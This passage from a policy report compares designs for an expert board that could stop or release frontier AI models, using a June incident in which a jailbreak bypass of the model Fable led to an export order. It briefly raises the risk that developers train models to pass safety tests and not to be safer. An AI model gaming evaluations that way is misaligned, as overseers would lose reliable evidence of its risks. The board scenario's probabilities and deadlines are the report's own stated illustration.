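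Critics suspect that Amodei's plan would protect large companies from competition. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing approval rules that keep generic medicines off the market. The thresholds partly address this concern because they exempt most start-ups, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

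### Altman's international forum

In June, Sam Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that he also asked them for an international "forum for discussion" that would set testing standards and analyse risks. Two weeks later, he went further in the Financial Times, saying the forum could be "a governance mechanism over the labs", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

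The United States would lead the forum, and governments, independent technical experts and others would take part. The forum would give countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" access to the technology. Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency and international aviation and financial standards as models.

The threat of losing access could influence countries and companies that depend on American models, but it would do little to restrain the laboratories that build them, because OpenAI cannot lose access to its own model. Some government would have to enforce the forum's standards on American developers, and the June order shows why other governments might hesitate to leave that to Washington. The order cut off foreigners everywhere, including those in allied countries. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition that frontier models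 could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the idea if civil society also helps set the standards. Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, thinks the forum would be better than every country improvising alone. She and her co-signatories want a global agency instead, because they believe AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Verification would be difficult for either body because developers train models inside data centres where outsiders see little, whereas nuclear inspectors can visit an enrichment plant.

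The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's domestic plan, the June blueprint, also cannot block a release. Altman's experts would therefore mainly set standards and give advice, while Amodei's evaluators could trigger a ban.

### The June case under three designs

The comparison below is this report's own illustration. No law or proposal contains these designs, and the deadlines and probabilities are invented.

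Suppose Congress had created a board of five technical experts with security clearances, staffed by CAISI's testers. The law lets models go on sale unless someone stops them, and it forbids officials to use export controls against a model for any danger the board is supposed to judge. Otherwise, officials could have ignored the board and sent the same letter. The board receives Amazon's report on Friday 12 June.

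The board's main task is to find out whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Suppose that on Friday the board estimates a 20% chance that the bypass did. If leaving a dangerous model on sale is again ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, the board should want sales stopped whenever that chance is above about 9%. So it should want Fable stopped that evening.

Over the weekend the testers put the same requests to weaker models, as Anthropic later did. Suppose weaker models would match Fable 90% of the time if the bypass was harmless and 10% of the time if it was dangerous. If they match it, the chance of danger falls from 20% to under 3%, and the board should want the model back on sale on Monday. On these figures, it was reasonable to stop Fable on Friday but not to keep it off the market for 18 days.

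Under a duty to answer, the commerce secretary could still issue his order on Friday. The board would publish its finding on Monday 15 June, and he would have seven days to lift the order or publish his reasons for keeping it. He could keep it by arguing publicly, for example, that a useful coding tool was too dangerous in foreign hands even if weaker ones existed. If he gave no reasons, Anthropic could go to court.

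Under a standing default, the board itself would stop the model on Friday and decide on Monday to release it. That decision would take effect on Thursday 18 June unless the secretary overrode it with a signed order that included his reasons and the board's finding. His order would lapse on 26 June, 14 days after the first stop, unless Congress extended it by law. Congress seldom acts that fast, so the deadline would favour release even if the secretary was right, and he would need to persuade the board before 26 June.

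If the board had the final decision, the secretary could only submit evidence to it. Fable would return on Monday, and the government's only immediate recourse would be a lawsuit.

| | As it happened | Advice with a duty to answer | Standing default with a costly override | Final decision by the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding party | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Board, unless the secretary overrides it | Board |
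| Deadline | None | Board reports in 3 days, secretary answers in 7 more | Decision in 3 days, takes effect 3 days later | Decision in 3 days |
| What the public learns | Mainly what Anthropic and reporters disclose | Board's finding and secretary's reasons | Board's finding, plus secretary's reasons if he overrides | Board's finding |
| Who can reverse the result | Secretary | Secretary, or a court if he gives no proper reasons | Secretary until 26 June, Congress, or a court | A court, or Congress by changing the law |
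| Fable returns | 1 July | When the secretary chooses | 18 June, or 26 June after an override | 15 June |

The three designs would have affected GPT-5.6 only if the law treated an official request to delay a release as a government decision. Officials would then have had to put the request to the board or publish their reasons. None of the designs would have changed what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, since no law compels a company to release a model. But the next company to get a worrying result may release its model anyway, and the board could object only if developers had to send it their internal test results.

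### Testing the designs against failure

Suppose three of the five members hope to work for a developer and judge its models leniently. Under a duty to answer, a minister can reject their finding, but many ministers would welcome an expert excuse to do nothing. Under a standing default, the lenient finding takes effect unless the minister overrides it and accepts the political consequences. If the board's decision is final, nobody can correct the board until the members' terms end or Congress changes the law.

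A government hostile to one developer creates the opposite problem. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the June order came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. This sequence does not prove that hostility motivated the order, but it is a reason to want rules that would hold up if it had. A hostile minister who had only a duty to answer could publish weak reasons and keep the order in place. Under a standing default, the order would expire after two weeks, and he would have to sign it alongside a finding that contradicted it.

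Making the board's decisions final looks like the safest option against such a minister, but after the Slaughter ruling an American president could probably dismiss the members and appoint others. In the United States, final decisions would therefore offer little more protection than the standing default, and they would be harder to correct if the board was captured. Another country might be able to protect its board members from dismissal. In any country, the law could borrow the framework's rule that no developer may be favoured or penalised for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and test record.

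The government might have secret intelligence that a foreign group is already using the bypass. The duty to answer would be nearly worthless if the minister could reply that his reasons were classified. Tiered disclosure would help if a cleared inspector checked the public version. Under the standing default, the override would expire on 26 June whether or not the evidence was secret, so the minister would need to show it to the board or to members of Congress with clearance. Under a final decision, an intelligence agency that refused to share its source with the board would probably lose the case. The agency might sometimes be right to refuse, and the board would then release a dangerous model in good faith.

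None of the three designs can recall a foreign model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit demonstration, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has generally published its models for others to run. An American board could stop domestic cloud companies from hosting such a model, but copies would remain in use elsewhere. The board's published findings would be more useful than its power to block, because hospitals and banks could use them to prepare for attacks.

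Open models also affect the board's decisions about American ones. If a jailbreak counts as serious only when it goes beyond what existing tools can do, each capable open model makes the next jailbreak score as less serious, and the least careful developer would gradually set the standard for everyone. A board could slow this by also considering how much skill an attacker would need to get the same result from the open model, but it can't sensibly ignore what is already available. Altman's forum might do more if it could persuade other countries to test models before publishing them, though the offer of access gives a country less reason to join if it already has a good open model.

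Finally, a test can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the board found in September that the weaker models had matched Fable in June only because the testers had made the task too easy. If the board only advised the minister, he could act on the correction immediately. Under the other two designs, the board would have to reopen its own decision, and members who care about their professional reputation may be slow to do that. A law could require the board to publish the error and, within 14 days, review every decision that relied on the test.

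A test that had been too strict would be easier to correct than one that had been too lenient. If a strict test held back a safe model, the model could still go on sale late, and the developer would lose some revenue. If a lenient test passed a dangerous model, millions of people might have used it for three months before the error was corrected, and nobody could withdraw it if the developer had published it openly. The board therefore has reason to want stronger evidence before passing an open model than before passing one the developer can switch off.

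### Delay, China and immature tests

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called Amodei's agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He warned of long queues and a disadvantage relative to China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026).

The wait for review would depend mostly on staffing. If six American developers each released eight frontier models a year and every review took 30 days, about four models would be under review at any time. Four teams could keep up on average, but the board would need one or two more to avoid delays when several models arrived together. The summer's improvised reviews also took time. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and Fable's users lost access to it for 18 days. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, partly because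 regulators assume that most of them won't work. An AI board could become similarly skeptical of new models and slow its reviews.

The law could let developers release a model if the board missed its deadline. That would protect them from a slow board, but a government that disliked oversight could then get every model released by cutting the board's budget. Funding the board through a levy on developers would make this harder.

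Whether a month's delay would help China depends partly on how far ahead American companies are. A review before release doesn't stop a laboratory from training its next model or using the finished one in its own research, so it delays sales more than technical progress. China also makes companies file public generative AI services with regulators, although those reviews concentrate on political and other content. The June order probably did American companies some commercial harm, because foreign customers learned that they could lose a model overnight. Clear rules and deadlines would make that less likely. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if reviews regularly took three months, or if the board also controlled how laboratories could use models internally.

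The objection that measurement is immature is the hardest to answer, because supporters of regulation largely accept it. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology says most of what OpenAI's plan would need has yet to be built. A board that blocks models on the basis of poor tests could do real damage, and developers might train their models to pass those tests instead of making them safer.

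But officials had to decide about Fable and GPT-5.6 with the same immature tests, which they did not publish. A weak test does less harm when outsiders can examine it and a minister can reject its result for stated reasons. This favours starting with a duty to answer. A statute could then move the board to a standing default once its testers had found, say, 80% of the weaknesses planted in a series of trial models by someone independent of the board and the developers.
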